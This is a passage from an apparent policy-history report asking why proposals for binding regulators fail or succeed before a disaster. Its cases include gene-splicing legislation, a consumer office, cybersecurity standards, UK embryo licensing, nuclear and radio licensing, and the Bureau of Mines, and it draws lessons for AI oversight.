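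## Three American proposals made without a disaster: gene splicing, consumer advocacy and cybersecurity

Between the 1970s and 2012, Congress considered regulating genetic engineering, creating an office to represent consumers, and setting security standards for power grids and other critical infrastructure. None of these proposals followed a disaster, and none became law. They differ considerably in the powers they would have granted and in who opposed them, so they help test the idea that companies resist binding powers but tolerate weaker ones.

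### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes, join the pieces, and put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object, because he feared that escaped bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into people. Nobody knew how likely that was. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) points out that the experiments that could have settled the question seemed too dangerous to do.

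Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of gene splicing, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how the work could resume. On the third evening, lawyers described the liability the scientists might face and warned that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson, who became NIH director later that year, thinks the warning made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they agreed, with only four or five votes against, that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards. A day later the NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules.

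NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, with biological containment, the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the lab. Institutions that took NIH money had to comply or risk losing it, but for private companies the guidelines were only advice. That June, about 30 industry representatives met the NIH director and hesitated to promise even voluntary compliance, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress. They were mainly worried about trade secrets.

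By then the public was paying attention, although the research had hurt nobody. Time's *Doomsday* reports that newspapers that had mostly ignored the subject ran scare headlines after Asilomar. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium that held up work at Harvard for seven months. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law would not let the government regulate all the research, and recommended a new law.

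Senator Edward Kennedy's bill went furthest. Latker's *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* reproduces the version he introduced, which would have required every project to register, whether its money was public or private. In committee, Kennedy revised the bill to put a new regulatory commission in charge. Representative Paul Rogers's rival House bill relied on the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), the department that contained NIH.

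The organized opposition came mostly from scientists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, worked hard against legislation. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had supported the moratorium, but *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how he came to regret it and campaigned from 1975 against any law. In June 1977, 137 scientists at a Gordon Conference, a research meeting, signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Four years earlier, participants in another Gordon Conference had voted to publish the first warning about the technique. Some of these scientists also had commercial ties. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen's work with Herbert Boyer, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.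 But the Office of Technology Assessment attributes the lobbying to scientists, not companies.

Harvard was willing to accept a federal law as long as it overrode local rules like the ones in Cambridge. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the override clause in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, the chairman of the House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Staff members found procedural errors in it, so Rogers wrote another that restored the clause. Kennedy wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules, but aides doubted that the Senate would pass his bill without some kind of override.

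This is close to what Moe would expect, since an institution was drafting the law that would regulate it. It also partly fits the prediction that an industry will accept binding powers when it fears something worse, but the local threat had weakened by then. Cambridge had let the research resume in February 1977 under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

The compromise that House staff drafted in the winter of 1977–78 gave critics of the earlier bills an expiry date and far less administrative detail, but its powers were still binding, not advisory. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo by Zimmerman, one of the staff members involved, describes a bill that would have applied the safety sections of the NIH guidelines to every laboratory for two years. The Secretary could have inspected laboratories, suspended grants, imposed $5,000 fines and asked a court for an injunction.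 A separate commission with "no regulatory role whatsoever" would have studied the subject. The House committee approved a bill, but Congress never enacted one. On June 1, 1978, Kennedy and five other senators wrote to the Secretary, Joseph Califano, that legislation would probably not pass and that he should use the authority he already had.

One existing law, which let Califano make rules to control communicable diseases, might have been enough. Zimmerman thought using it would be legal but reported that many people considered it a bad precedent, and department lawyers warned that Califano might exceed his authority. He instead acted less directly. In December 1978 he revised the guidelines to require that members of the public make up a fifth of each local safety committee, and the revision also relaxed the containment rules for most experiments. He also told the FDA to begin writing a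 rule that would require companies to follow the guidelines to get approval for products developed with gene splicing.

The guidelines had some influence on companies even without a law. Genentech chose to make an artificial insulin gene partly to avoid the restrictions on natural human DNA. But grant recipients didn't always comply. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene in early 1977 with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the mistake, they kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them.

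New evidence may explain the bills' failure as well as the lobbying does. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for tighter restrictions in 1974, concluded from his own experiments that the weakened laboratory strain of E. coli posed no danger to people. In June 1977 a meeting of infectious disease specialists found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Other experiments suggested that genes sometimes move between higher and lower organisms in nature, which made the technique look less novel. Critics had reason to be suspicious, because the scientists who circulated these findings wanted to get on with their work. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained that NIH was weakening the guidelines without scientific criteria. But Curtiss had earlier argued for caution against his own interests, and later experience has mostly supported the reassuring findings.

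Uncertainty about what rule to write doesn't explain this case well, because Zimmerman says everyone involved expected the rule to be the NIH guidelines. The scientists' lobbying had made binding powers politically harder to pass, and as the danger came to seem smaller, legislators had less reason to take on that difficulty. Weak capacity explains less. The NIH committee had little expertise in public health, and its parent agency existed to promote research, but those were reasons to create Kennedy's commission rather than to leave companies unregulated.

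### An office to speak for consumers

Campaigners for a federal consumer agency worried about familiar harms, such as high prices and unsafe goods, and about how regulators made decisions. A company could pay lawyers to appear at every hearing that affected it, but its customers rarely could, for the reasons Olson gave. The campaigners wanted a government office that would argue the consumers' side before other agencies and in court. Kendall (1975) notes in a White House memo, *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*, that the sponsors promised the office would have no legal power to make businesses change their practices.

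For years the idea looked popular. The House passed an early version by 344 to 44 in October 1971, according to *Consumer Protection Agency*, a statement in the Congressional Record (Holifield, 1973). A Senate committee approved another version by 12 to 1 in March 1975. According to a supporter's 1978 commentary, reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2022), the bill's backers by 1977 included President Carter, the Speaker of the House, and some 150 consumer, labor and other groups, and the public favored it by two to one in Harris polls. Ralph Nader called it the most important consumer issue of the decade and threatened to campaign against members of Congress who gave in to business.

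The Harvard Crimson reported that the bill had seemed likely to pass easily until the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led a massive lobbying effort against it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned of a "super agency" that could intervene in any regulatory proceeding and pay for consumer activists. Supporters retreated to a substitute bill that proposed an Office of Consumer Representation. According to the roll-call database Voteview, this office would have had no regulatory authority. Voteview also records a proposal to divide the job among separate consumer counsels in 23 departments. The House still rejected the bill on February 8, 1978, by 227 votes to 189 (Voteview, *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*), and Congress created no consumer office in any form.

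The next morning the National Association of Manufacturers told its members, in a message reproduced by Common Dreams (2023), that business deserved "all the credit" for the bill's defeat. Nader agreed about the cause in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency’s Defeat*, writing that members of the House had no quarrel with the bill but couldn't risk alienating business donors. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, so their agreement is less convincing than it may seem. A trade association wants its members to think their dues are well spent, and a defeated campaigner would rather blame money than his own arguments. Congressman Nick Rahall (1978), a Democrat who opposed the bill, said that existing agencies should do the job and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for another bureaucracy. That view was popular at the time, and he may have sincerely held it.

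The vote doesn't fit well with the claim that industry will tolerate a weak body. In the earlier invented example of a safety law, companies accepted a voluntary testing office because it would cost each of them only $1 million in staff time. The consumer office couldn't have issued orders either, but it could have influenced agencies that had binding powers. Suppose it intervened in 50 proceedings a year, each worth $20 million to the companies involved, and made them five percentage points less likely to win. That would cost them $50 million a year. It would also have given consumers a permanent, tax-funded lobbyist, much like the help for poorly organized groups that McCubbins and colleagues describe.

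The consumer office's broad role probably also helped its opponents. An agency that regulates one industry draws opposition mainly from that industry, but an office that could appear at any hearing gave every regulated company a reason to oppose it. Olson thought business as a whole was too large a group to organize easily, but this shared threat may have made organizing easier. Companies seem to tolerate bodies that don't change what binding regulators do, so a testing office whose findings another agency had to act on might meet the same resistance as the consumer office.

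Delegation theory explains little of this. The office would have had no power to decide anything, so legislators would have delegated almost no authority, and there was no new technology to be uncertain about. The ally principle also suggests that the bill should have passed more easily in 1978, when one party controlled Congress and the White House, than in 1971 under President Nixon, but it faced more difficulty in 1978. This may be because House members can safely vote for a popular bill if they expect the Senate or the president to stop it. Carter was ready to sign this one, so by 1978 their votes were more likely to matter. Industry opposition explains more here than in the gene-splicing case, though it is hard to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the general dislike of bureaucracy that the lobbyists appealed to.

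### Security standards for critical infrastructure

Security officials in 2012 feared that hackers could disable the systems that supply power, water and communications. Companies own much of this infrastructure, and an attack would also harm people who are not their customers. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a law requiring the companies to meet security standards, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Lieberman said most security experts would call cyberattack and cybertheft the country's most serious threat (Congressional Record, 2012).

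The Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and Senate Republicans mostly took its side. In July the sponsors gave up the binding powers. Their new text drew on a compromise by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Jon Kyl, according to Inside Privacy, and offered companies incentives to meet standards voluntarily. It proposed a council that was very nearly an advisory body. Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* describes a council of agencies that would assess the risks in each industry and coordinate the adoption of voluntary practices that companies had recommended.

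The Senate voted 84 to 11 on July 26 to take up the revised bill. A week later its supporters tried to end debate, which takes 60 votes, and got 52, with 46 against. Rosenzweig (2012), in *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, notes that the vote failed despite letters from the director of the National Security Agency and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The majority leader, Harry Reid, tried again on November 14 and fell short, 51 to 47, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*.

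Just before the August vote, Reid complained in a speech available on GovInfo that the Chamber still objected even though the sponsors had made the standards voluntary. The Chamber's stated reason, in the Congressional Digest, was that the government would still be too involved in writing the standards. It may also have expected voluntary standards to become effectively mandatory later, for example if a court used them to judge whether a company had been negligent, or if a future Congress added penalties. The Chamber also preferred two other bills, one of which had passed the House in April, so it could reject the compromise and still hope for a law it liked.

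Sincere doubts about the rules don't explain the result well. Hackers change their methods quickly, so a detailed standard may be out of date within a year or two. Dark Reading reported that the Chamber also argued the bill could hinder security. Such doubts about what to require, or about the department's ability to enforce it, are good reasons to prefer voluntary standards that companies help to write, but the July text already offered those. To explain the result, the doubts would have to extend to the government giving any advice at all, and few people believed it should give none.

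A dispute over procedure is a better alternative explanation. Next TV's *Senate Cybersecurity Bill Fails to Make It to Floor Vote* attributes the August vote to the parties' failure to agree on which amendments to allow. Some senators might have supported the bill after a fuller debate. But the rush before the August recess can't explain the second defeat in November, and a fight over amendments also lets senators stop a bill without openly opposing it. In both votes, most senators wanted to move ahead. Epstein and O'Halloran ask whether Congress would gain by delegating, but that question matters less when 46 senators can block a decision.

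President Obama then acted alone, signing an executive order on February 12, 2013 directing NIST, the standards institute that now houses CAISI, to develop a cybersecurity framework with industry. NIST published it a year later as a set of voluntary practices that companies could adapt. The order also directed agencies that already regulated infrastructure to check whether their requirements were adequate. Those agencies kept their existing powers, but the order couldn't create new ones.

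### Comparing the cases

| | Public attention | Unity of opponents | Powers proposed | Powers enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gene splicing, 1974–78** | High from 1975, without an accident | Divided: many scientists opposed any law, while some universities wanted one that overrode local rules | Inspections, fines and injunctions for all laboratories | None by statute; NIH guidelines covered only institutions it funded |
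| **Consumer office, 1971–78** | Wide support in polls, but it's unclear how closely voters followed the bill | Business mostly united | A right to argue for consumers before agencies and courts | None |
| **Cybersecurity, 2012–13** | Strong among security officials, less clear among voters | Chamber of Commerce and most Senate Republicans | Mandatory standards, then voluntary ones | None by statute; a voluntary framework under an executive order |

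In Moe's theory, a weak agency is the product of a bargain over a bill. None of these bills produced such an agency, even though supporters of two of them made large concessions. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that the status quo usually survives and that modest changes are less common than expected. The NIH guidelines and the NIST framework came from the executive branch, which could issue them without a vote in Congress. A president or department head can convene experts and publish advice, but usually can't fine or license companies without a statute. New bodies may therefore often be advisory because officials can create that kind of body without Congress, not because opponents insisted on weak powers. To tell which happened, we can check whether a law created the body and, if so, what the bill contained before opponents had it changed.

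The executive branch also responded more mildly than the fifth prediction would suggest. Califano did not use an old disease-control law that might have let him regulate every laboratory at once. This counts against the idea that officials will use existing statutes when attention rises, though he did try to use the FDA's authority over products.

These three cases were chosen because the proposals failed, so they can't show how often proposals for binding powers fail before a disaster. They also failed for different reasons, and in the gene-splicing case Congress may have been right that the danger was smaller than it had looked. A list of successes would give a different impression. It would include the licensing authority for embryo research that Britain's Parliament set up without waiting for anything to go wrong.

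## Cases that do not fit the theory

In Britain, it is a crime to create or use a human embryo in a laboratory without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Parliament passed this law in 1990 without a prior disaster. Two American regulators, for nuclear power and for radio, also got binding powers without a mass-casualty accident in their industries. Other American agencies can only investigate and recommend, even though they deal with fatal accidents.

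### A licence instead of a ban

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on what the law should allow. Its terms of reference, quoted in *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families*, covered "recent and potential developments", so its job included problems that hadn't arisen yet.

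Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, later told the Commons that the subject was not widely controversial, or even widely known, when ministers chose Warnock to chair the committee (UK Parliament, 1990). But Peter Braude, who did embryo research in the 1980s, said in a talk that the government appointed the committee to calm hysteria about the science (Progress Educational Trust, *How Did We Get Here?*). Clarke had a motive to make the government look far-sighted, but neither man mentions an accident.

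Warnock's committee reported in July 1984. It wanted Parliament to allow research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization, under licence from a new statutory body. The main scientific and medical organizations and the Church of England welcomed the report, but the Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many politicians opposed it. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how most speakers in both Houses that autumn were firmly against embryo research.

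The hostile debate in the Lords took place on October 31. On November 13, leaders of the Medical Research Council, which funded some of the work, and of the obstetricians' professional college agreed to recommend a Voluntary Licensing Authority. A council memo from the week before reported that the responsible minister, worried by pressure for a moratorium, was considering asking them for voluntary self-regulation. Up to this point, the case fits the theory quite well, because a profession that feared a strict law offered a body with no legal powers.

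The threat to embryo research grew in December 1984, when the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban all creation and use of human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The Commons backed it in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. Its opponents then made long speeches until it ran out of time, but researchers now knew that most of the MPs who had voted were willing to stop their work.

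Suppose unregulated research is worth 100 to a laboratory, licensed research is worth 80 because of paperwork and refusals, and banned research is worth zero. If the chance of a ban without a licensing law is p, opposing the law is worth 100(1 − p). The laboratory should therefore accept licensing once p is above 20 percent, even if it dislikes regulators as much as before.

By 1990, according to Clarke, the scientists and doctors who did the research accepted the need for a law. The voluntary authority had not failed, and a minister told the Commons that the government knew of no embryo research in the country without the authority's approval. But the authority could not protect researchers from another bill like Powell's, and it could not stop anyone who chose to ignore it. Clarke explained in the decisive debate, according to UK Parliament's record, that a scientist could lawfully try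 to clone a person.

The government also arranged the vote in an unusual way. It took no position on embryo research, let its MPs vote as they liked, and sent the Lords a bill with two versions of one clause. The first version let the new authority license research as well as fertility treatment and embryo storage. The second left out research, making it unlawful. The Lords chose licensing, and the Commons rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193. Members could have kept research unregulated by defeating the whole bill, but neither version of the clause would have created a purely advisory authority.

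Clarke argued that the authority should be independent because ministers, if they made the decisions, would always be under pressure to take sides on medical and scientific questions. This argument does not depend on expertise. Granting binding powers usually hurts legislators politically, but on a subject this divisive they may gain by handing the decisions to somebody else.

Supporters of embryo research could also point to particular people who would benefit. Preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) tests an embryo for inherited disease before doctors place it in the womb. In a 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. PGD also divided opponents of the research. Powell was willing to allow it, so the chairman of an anti-abortion lawyers' group withdrew his support for the bill. Five days before the Commons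 vote in 1990, a London hospital team announced the first pregnancies after PGD. Families who carried a genetic disease had some of the influence that victims' relatives have after a disaster, although they campaigned for the research and not for its regulation.

The case is less anticipatory than it looks, because members who believed that an embryo is a person thought the harm was already happening in known laboratories. They didn't have to persuade anyone to act on a forecast, as campaigners against a danger that may arrive in ten years must, however strongly they feel.

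The compromise has lasted. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics credits the Act with more than 35 years of successful regulation, though it thinks new science is now straining the law.

### Reactors and radio stations

Private companies had no freedom to lose when American nuclear licensing began. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that a 1946 law made atomic energy a virtual government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Companies could not use the technology commercially, and secrecy rules kept most of the data from them. In 1953, companies told Congress that industrial progress would be impossible unless it relaxed those rules.

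A 1954 law allowed private companies into nuclear power under licence. A utility had to submit a safety analysis to get a construction permit. After the utility built the plant, the Atomic Energy Commission checked that it met all the safety requirements before allowing the utility to load fuel.

Veto points usually protect an industry from regulation, but in 1954 they protected the government's monopoly, so a company that helped kill the bill would have kept itself out of the business. The AEC soon made entry more attractive by offering to subsidize research and waive charges for government-owned fuel for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants. Others held back, partly because of the hazards and partly because nuclear power was unlikely to be profitable soon.

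The danger was also easier to imagine than most future dangers. No reactor accident had alarmed the public, but people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Industry leaders themselves realized that one bad accident could set them back by years.

The AEC did not use its powers as fully as the law allowed. The 1954 law told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and one commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it got started. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental type of reactor in Michigan, although its own safety advisory committee had reservations. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's conflicting duties gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, says in *Our History* that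 it was difficult to protect the public without holding back the industry. Congress may grant binding powers early when it expects the regulator to help an industry grow, but such a regulator has a reason not to use them.

Many radio companies wanted more regulation than they had. The Commerce Department had been assigning frequencies under a 1912 law written before broadcasting existed, but courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the law gave it no discretion to do so. Stations could then ignore the department's conditions on their frequency, power or hours, and the result was chaos on the air, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that broadcasters asked the government to restore order. In February 1927, Congress created the Federal Radio Commission and let it decide who could broadcast. *February 1927*, from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences,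 describes the commission's task as fitting 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths.

An advisory commission would have been little use to radio stations. It could have recommended frequencies and power levels, but a station that cut its transmitting power as advised would have lost listeners to a neighbor that didn't. Companies have much more reason to want a regulator that can compel them all when they harm one another than when they harm the public.

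The economist Thomas Hazlett doubts that interference explains the law. He argues that a court had already found another remedy in 1926, when it protected an established station's frequency from a newcomer much as it would have protected land (summarized in Moss and Fein, 2003, *Radio Regulation Revisited*). His own explanation is close to Stigler's theory. He thinks the large stations accepted licensing because it would keep out competitors, and in a summary for the Cato Institute he adds that they supplied the law's "public interest" language.

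Moss and Fein don't deny that companies sought advantages, but they think many legislators sincerely feared that a few owners would control what one congressman called "the most potent political instrument of the future". Independent stations had warned Congress about monopoly. The law also restricted foreign ownership, which existing station owners were unlikely to have asked for because it reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations.

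Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, cites as further evidence that Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, after seeing how it worked for seven years. The re-enactment makes a simple mistake a less likely explanation, but it is less useful for choosing between the other two, because legislators who feared monopoly could also have been satisfied with the results.

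The radio commission is an exception only if Congress created it to prevent a monopoly. A Commerce Department official testified that there was no sign of one yet in Chicago, the market that worried senators, so a commission created for that purpose was anticipatory. If Congress instead wanted to end interference, the commission was a response to harm that had already occurred.

### Advice after a disaster

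In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 explosions at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. The following year Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine a company or close a plant. The board does not seem to fit the theory that public anger and identifiable victims lead to binding powers.

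The Chemical Safety Board's lack of regulatory power looks less strange beside the rest of the 1990 law that created it, which also told OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency to write binding rules for preventing chemical accidents. Congress gave the new powers to agencies that already had inspectors. The NTSB has a similar history. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the FAA, with broad powers over aviation safety. The FAA could already ground aircraft when the NTSB opened in 1967.

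So the two boards are advisory partly because other agencies have the binding powers. Keeping investigation separate from regulation also has advantages. An engineer may speak more openly to an investigator who can't fine the company or take away anyone's licence. To encourage this openness, Congress barred the use of either board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Separation also lets investigators criticize the regulator, as the NTSB did after the Alaska Airlines accident. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, OSHA fined the company $21 million. The Chemical Safety Board's report blamed BP and also found that OSHA had inspected too few refineries.

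Both boards can also compel evidence, which points to good-faith design more than to company lobbying.

The arrangement can still fail badly. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor but had no power to require them. The FAA could have ordered the changes but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Giving the NTSB the power to ground aircraft might have saved that flight, though it might also have made witnesses more guarded in later investigations.

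A fair test of the theory should look at all the powers the government holds over an industry, not at one agency. It would be a mistake to count the NTSB as a weak response to air crashes, because the FAA can turn its recommendations into rules. No regulator has the job of doing that with the findings of an office like CAISI. The federal Bureau of Mines is a better example than the NTSB of a response to disaster that was only advisory. Congress created it in 1910 after a series of mine explosions and did not allow it to regulate mines.

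### One condition or five

Five conditions recur in the cases where binding powers came early: the industry wanted a regulator, the industry feared a worse law, the state owned or claimed the resource, companies disagreed with each other, or people with strong moral views were involved. The table shows which of these conditions were present in those cases and in the three failed American proposals. Some of the entries are debatable.

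| | Industry demand | Fear of a worse law | State ownership | Split industry | Moral constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embryo research** (licensing, 1990) | Some, for legal certainty | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Nuclear power** (licensing, 1954) | Yes, for access | No | Yes | Little sign of it | No |
| **Radio** (licensing, 1927) | Yes | Unclear | Congress claimed the airwaves | Yes | No |
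| **Gene splicing** (no law) | From some universities | Weak by 1977 | No | Yes, among scientists and universities | Some |
| **Consumer office** (no law) | No | No | No | Mostly no | Some |
| **Cybersecurity** (no law) | No | No | No | Mostly no | No |

With five conditions to choose from, it is possible to explain almost any strong regulator that appeared without a disaster. If each condition were present in half of all proposals, independently of the others, 31 out of every 32 proposals would have at least one. The conditions can also be present without leading to a strong regulator. In the case of gene splicing, four of the five were at least partly present, and Congress still passed no legislation.

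Some of the conditions are more suspect than others. The earlier predictions included fear of a worse law and a split industry, so the British case is fair evidence for fear of a worse law. Industry demand comes from Stigler's theory. State ownership and moral engagement are harder to justify, since they are on the list mainly because of the nuclear and embryo cases.

The five questions may largely reduce to one, which is what the industry expected to happen if the bill failed. Embryo researchers expected more attempts at a ban, companies that wanted to build reactors expected to remain shut out, and broadcasters expected more interference. All three groups had reason to want a regulator. The opponents of the failed American bills could expect to be comfortable without one. Most gene-splicing scientists would keep working under guidelines they had helped to write, and businesses would face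 no consumer advocate and no security standards.

This version is simpler, and it explains why the other conditions matter. A moral campaign can make a ban more likely, and state ownership can make exclusion the default. It also fits the rest of the theory, because companies that expect to lose from inaction will not spend money to block a bill.

This rule has the same weakness as the list because it was devised after the outcomes were known. A rule that sorted the six cases by coin toss would get them all right once in 64 tries, so a person who tried many rules could easily find one that fit by chance. For AI, researchers could avoid this problem by recording before a vote what developers expect to happen if no bill passes, based on their own statements about state laws or other threats, and then checking whether they oppose the bill.

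### Failed bills and quiet successes

Six cases can't show how common these patterns are, especially when people tend to remember the same kinds of cases. Bills that die in committee are easy to forget because they leave no agency behind. A writer who starts from famous disasters will miss regulators that prevented one, and can easily overlook OSHA and the CPSC, which got binding powers without any one sudden catastrophe.

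Leaving out the failures can change the conclusion as well as the numbers. In an invented example, legislators consider 100 proposals for regulators in calm periods and 20 after disasters.

| | Proposals | Binding agency | Advisory agency | No agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before a disaster** | 100 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| **After a disaster** | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In this example, 15 of the 20 agencies created in calm periods are advisory, or 75 percent, compared with 40 percent of those created after disasters. A proposal made in a calm period has a 15 percent chance of producing an advisory agency, close to the 20 percent chance after a disaster. But its chance of producing a binding agency is only 5 percent, compared with 30 percent after a disaster. The advisory share is therefore higher in calm periods mainly because more proposals for strong regulators fail, not because calm turns strong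 regulators into weak ones. Data on the created agencies alone could wrongly suggest the second explanation.

Regulators created before a disaster might tend to be advisory either because opponents weaken bills in return for letting them pass or because strong bills usually just die. In the first case, someone drafting a bill can start with strong powers and expect to bargain. In the second, starting strong may mean getting nothing.

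A proper test would start with a random sample of proposals, including those that never reached a vote. For each one, researchers would record how many people the danger had already harmed, how much news coverage it was getting, what powers the first draft contained, and what powers became law. They would also note whether another agency already held binding powers over the industry, and what companies said they expected if the bill failed. The people judging those expectations shouldn't know the outcome. Researchers should count the powers an agency had on the day it opened, because otherwise a weak agency that gained powers after a later disaster would seem to have been strong from the start.

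About 35 proposals of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference between true rates of 5 and 30 percent, but if the rates were 10 and 20 percent, it would take about 200 of each. That is a lot of reading, but political scientists have done comparable work. Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 laws for how much they delegated, though all of them had passed. Baumgartner and colleagues included failures among their 98 issues, but only some of those issues involved regulators.

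Nobody seems to have published a count of agencies by both origin and powers. The closest work is probably a study by the political scientists William Howell and David Lewis of 425 American agencies established between 1946 and 1995. They found that agencies created by executive action were less insulated from the president than those created by statute, but they did not compare agencies by whether a disaster came first.

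A sample drawn only from the United States would also not show how much the pattern depends on Congress. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and since 2023 China has required security assessments for public AI services that could influence opinion. Both acted before an AI disaster had occurred, so a theory built on American committees, filibusters and vetoes may not apply to governments that make laws differently.

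## Whether advisory agencies later gain binding powers

In May 1910 Congress was about to create a federal Bureau of Mines that could study mining accidents but not inspect mines. Representative William B. Wilson, a coal miner and former union officer, had wanted more but still called the bureau "a solid beginning and we shall go on making it stronger", according to Hellraisers Journal's *Congressman Wilson on Plan to Establish Bureau of Mines* (1910).

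The congressman saw an advisory agency as a first step toward binding powers. It hires experts, gathers evidence and wins the support of the people it helps, so legislators have an existing agency to strengthen once the public starts paying attention. The opposing view is that an advisory agency is a substitute for binding powers. Once legislators have set up an office to study a danger, they can say they have acted, and campaigners can no longer complain that nobody is working on it. One agency could have both effects, so its supporters need to know which is larger.

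### The supporter's choice

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a binding law is worth 100 to its supporters and has a 0.1 chance of passing, so campaigning for it is worth 10. An advisory agency is worth only 20, but it has a 0.8 chance of being created and, if created, a 0.1 chance of later gaining binding powers worth another 100. Campaigning for the agency is therefore worth 0.8 × (20 + 10) = 24, so supporters should choose it.

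This assumes that supporters whose bill fails never get another chance. Let r be the chance that Congress later passes a binding law if no agency exists. The first bill fails with probability 0.9 if it is binding and 0.2 if it is advisory, so the two campaigns are worth

binding: 10 + 0.9 × 100r = 10 + 90r

advisory: 24 + 0.2 × 100r = 24 + 20r

Creating an advisory agency and holding out for a binding law are worth the same when r, the chance of a later binding law if no agency is created, is 0.2. If r is 0.3, holding out is worth 37 and the agency only 30, because creating the agency would cut the chance of a later binding law from 30 percent to 10 percent.

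But if the first-step view is right, the agency makes a later law more likely. Suppose r is 0.2 and the agency raises the chance to 0.3. The advisory campaign is then worth 44 and the binding one 28. The choice depends mostly on how much the agency changes the odds of a later law. History is an imperfect guide to this effect because we never see the same country both with and without the agency.

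### The Bureau of Mines

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 after mining disasters, so it was not an anticipatory agency. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research*, an official history (Breslin 2010), reports that explosions killed more than 600 coal miners in December 1907 alone. The 1910 act (text on GovInfo) directed the bureau to investigate mining methods and publish recommendations, but Section 5 denied its staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines in the states.

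The bureau trained over 50,000 miners in first aid, rescue and firefighting in its first year. In 1911 it set off an explosion in an experimental mine near Pittsburgh, which helped prove that coal dust can explode without gas. But mine owners were slow to take its advice. The bureau tested explosives and listed the ones least likely to ignite gas. These made up about 10 percent of the explosives used in coal mines in 1910 and did not pass 50 percent until 1940.

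Congress added the main powers in three stages. The dates and powers below come from *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* and *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed*, both by MSHA, the agency that now enforces mine safety.

| Law | Deaths shortly before | Powers added | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1941** | 277 in six disasters during 1940 | Entry to coal mines for inspections | No power to make owners fix anything |
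| **1952** | 119 at West Frankfort, Illinois | Mandatory standards, and orders to withdraw miners from imminent danger | No fines for breaking the standards, and an exemption for mines with fewer than 15 workers |
| **1969** | 78 at Farmington, West Virginia | Mandatory fines and criminal penalties | Covered only coal mines |

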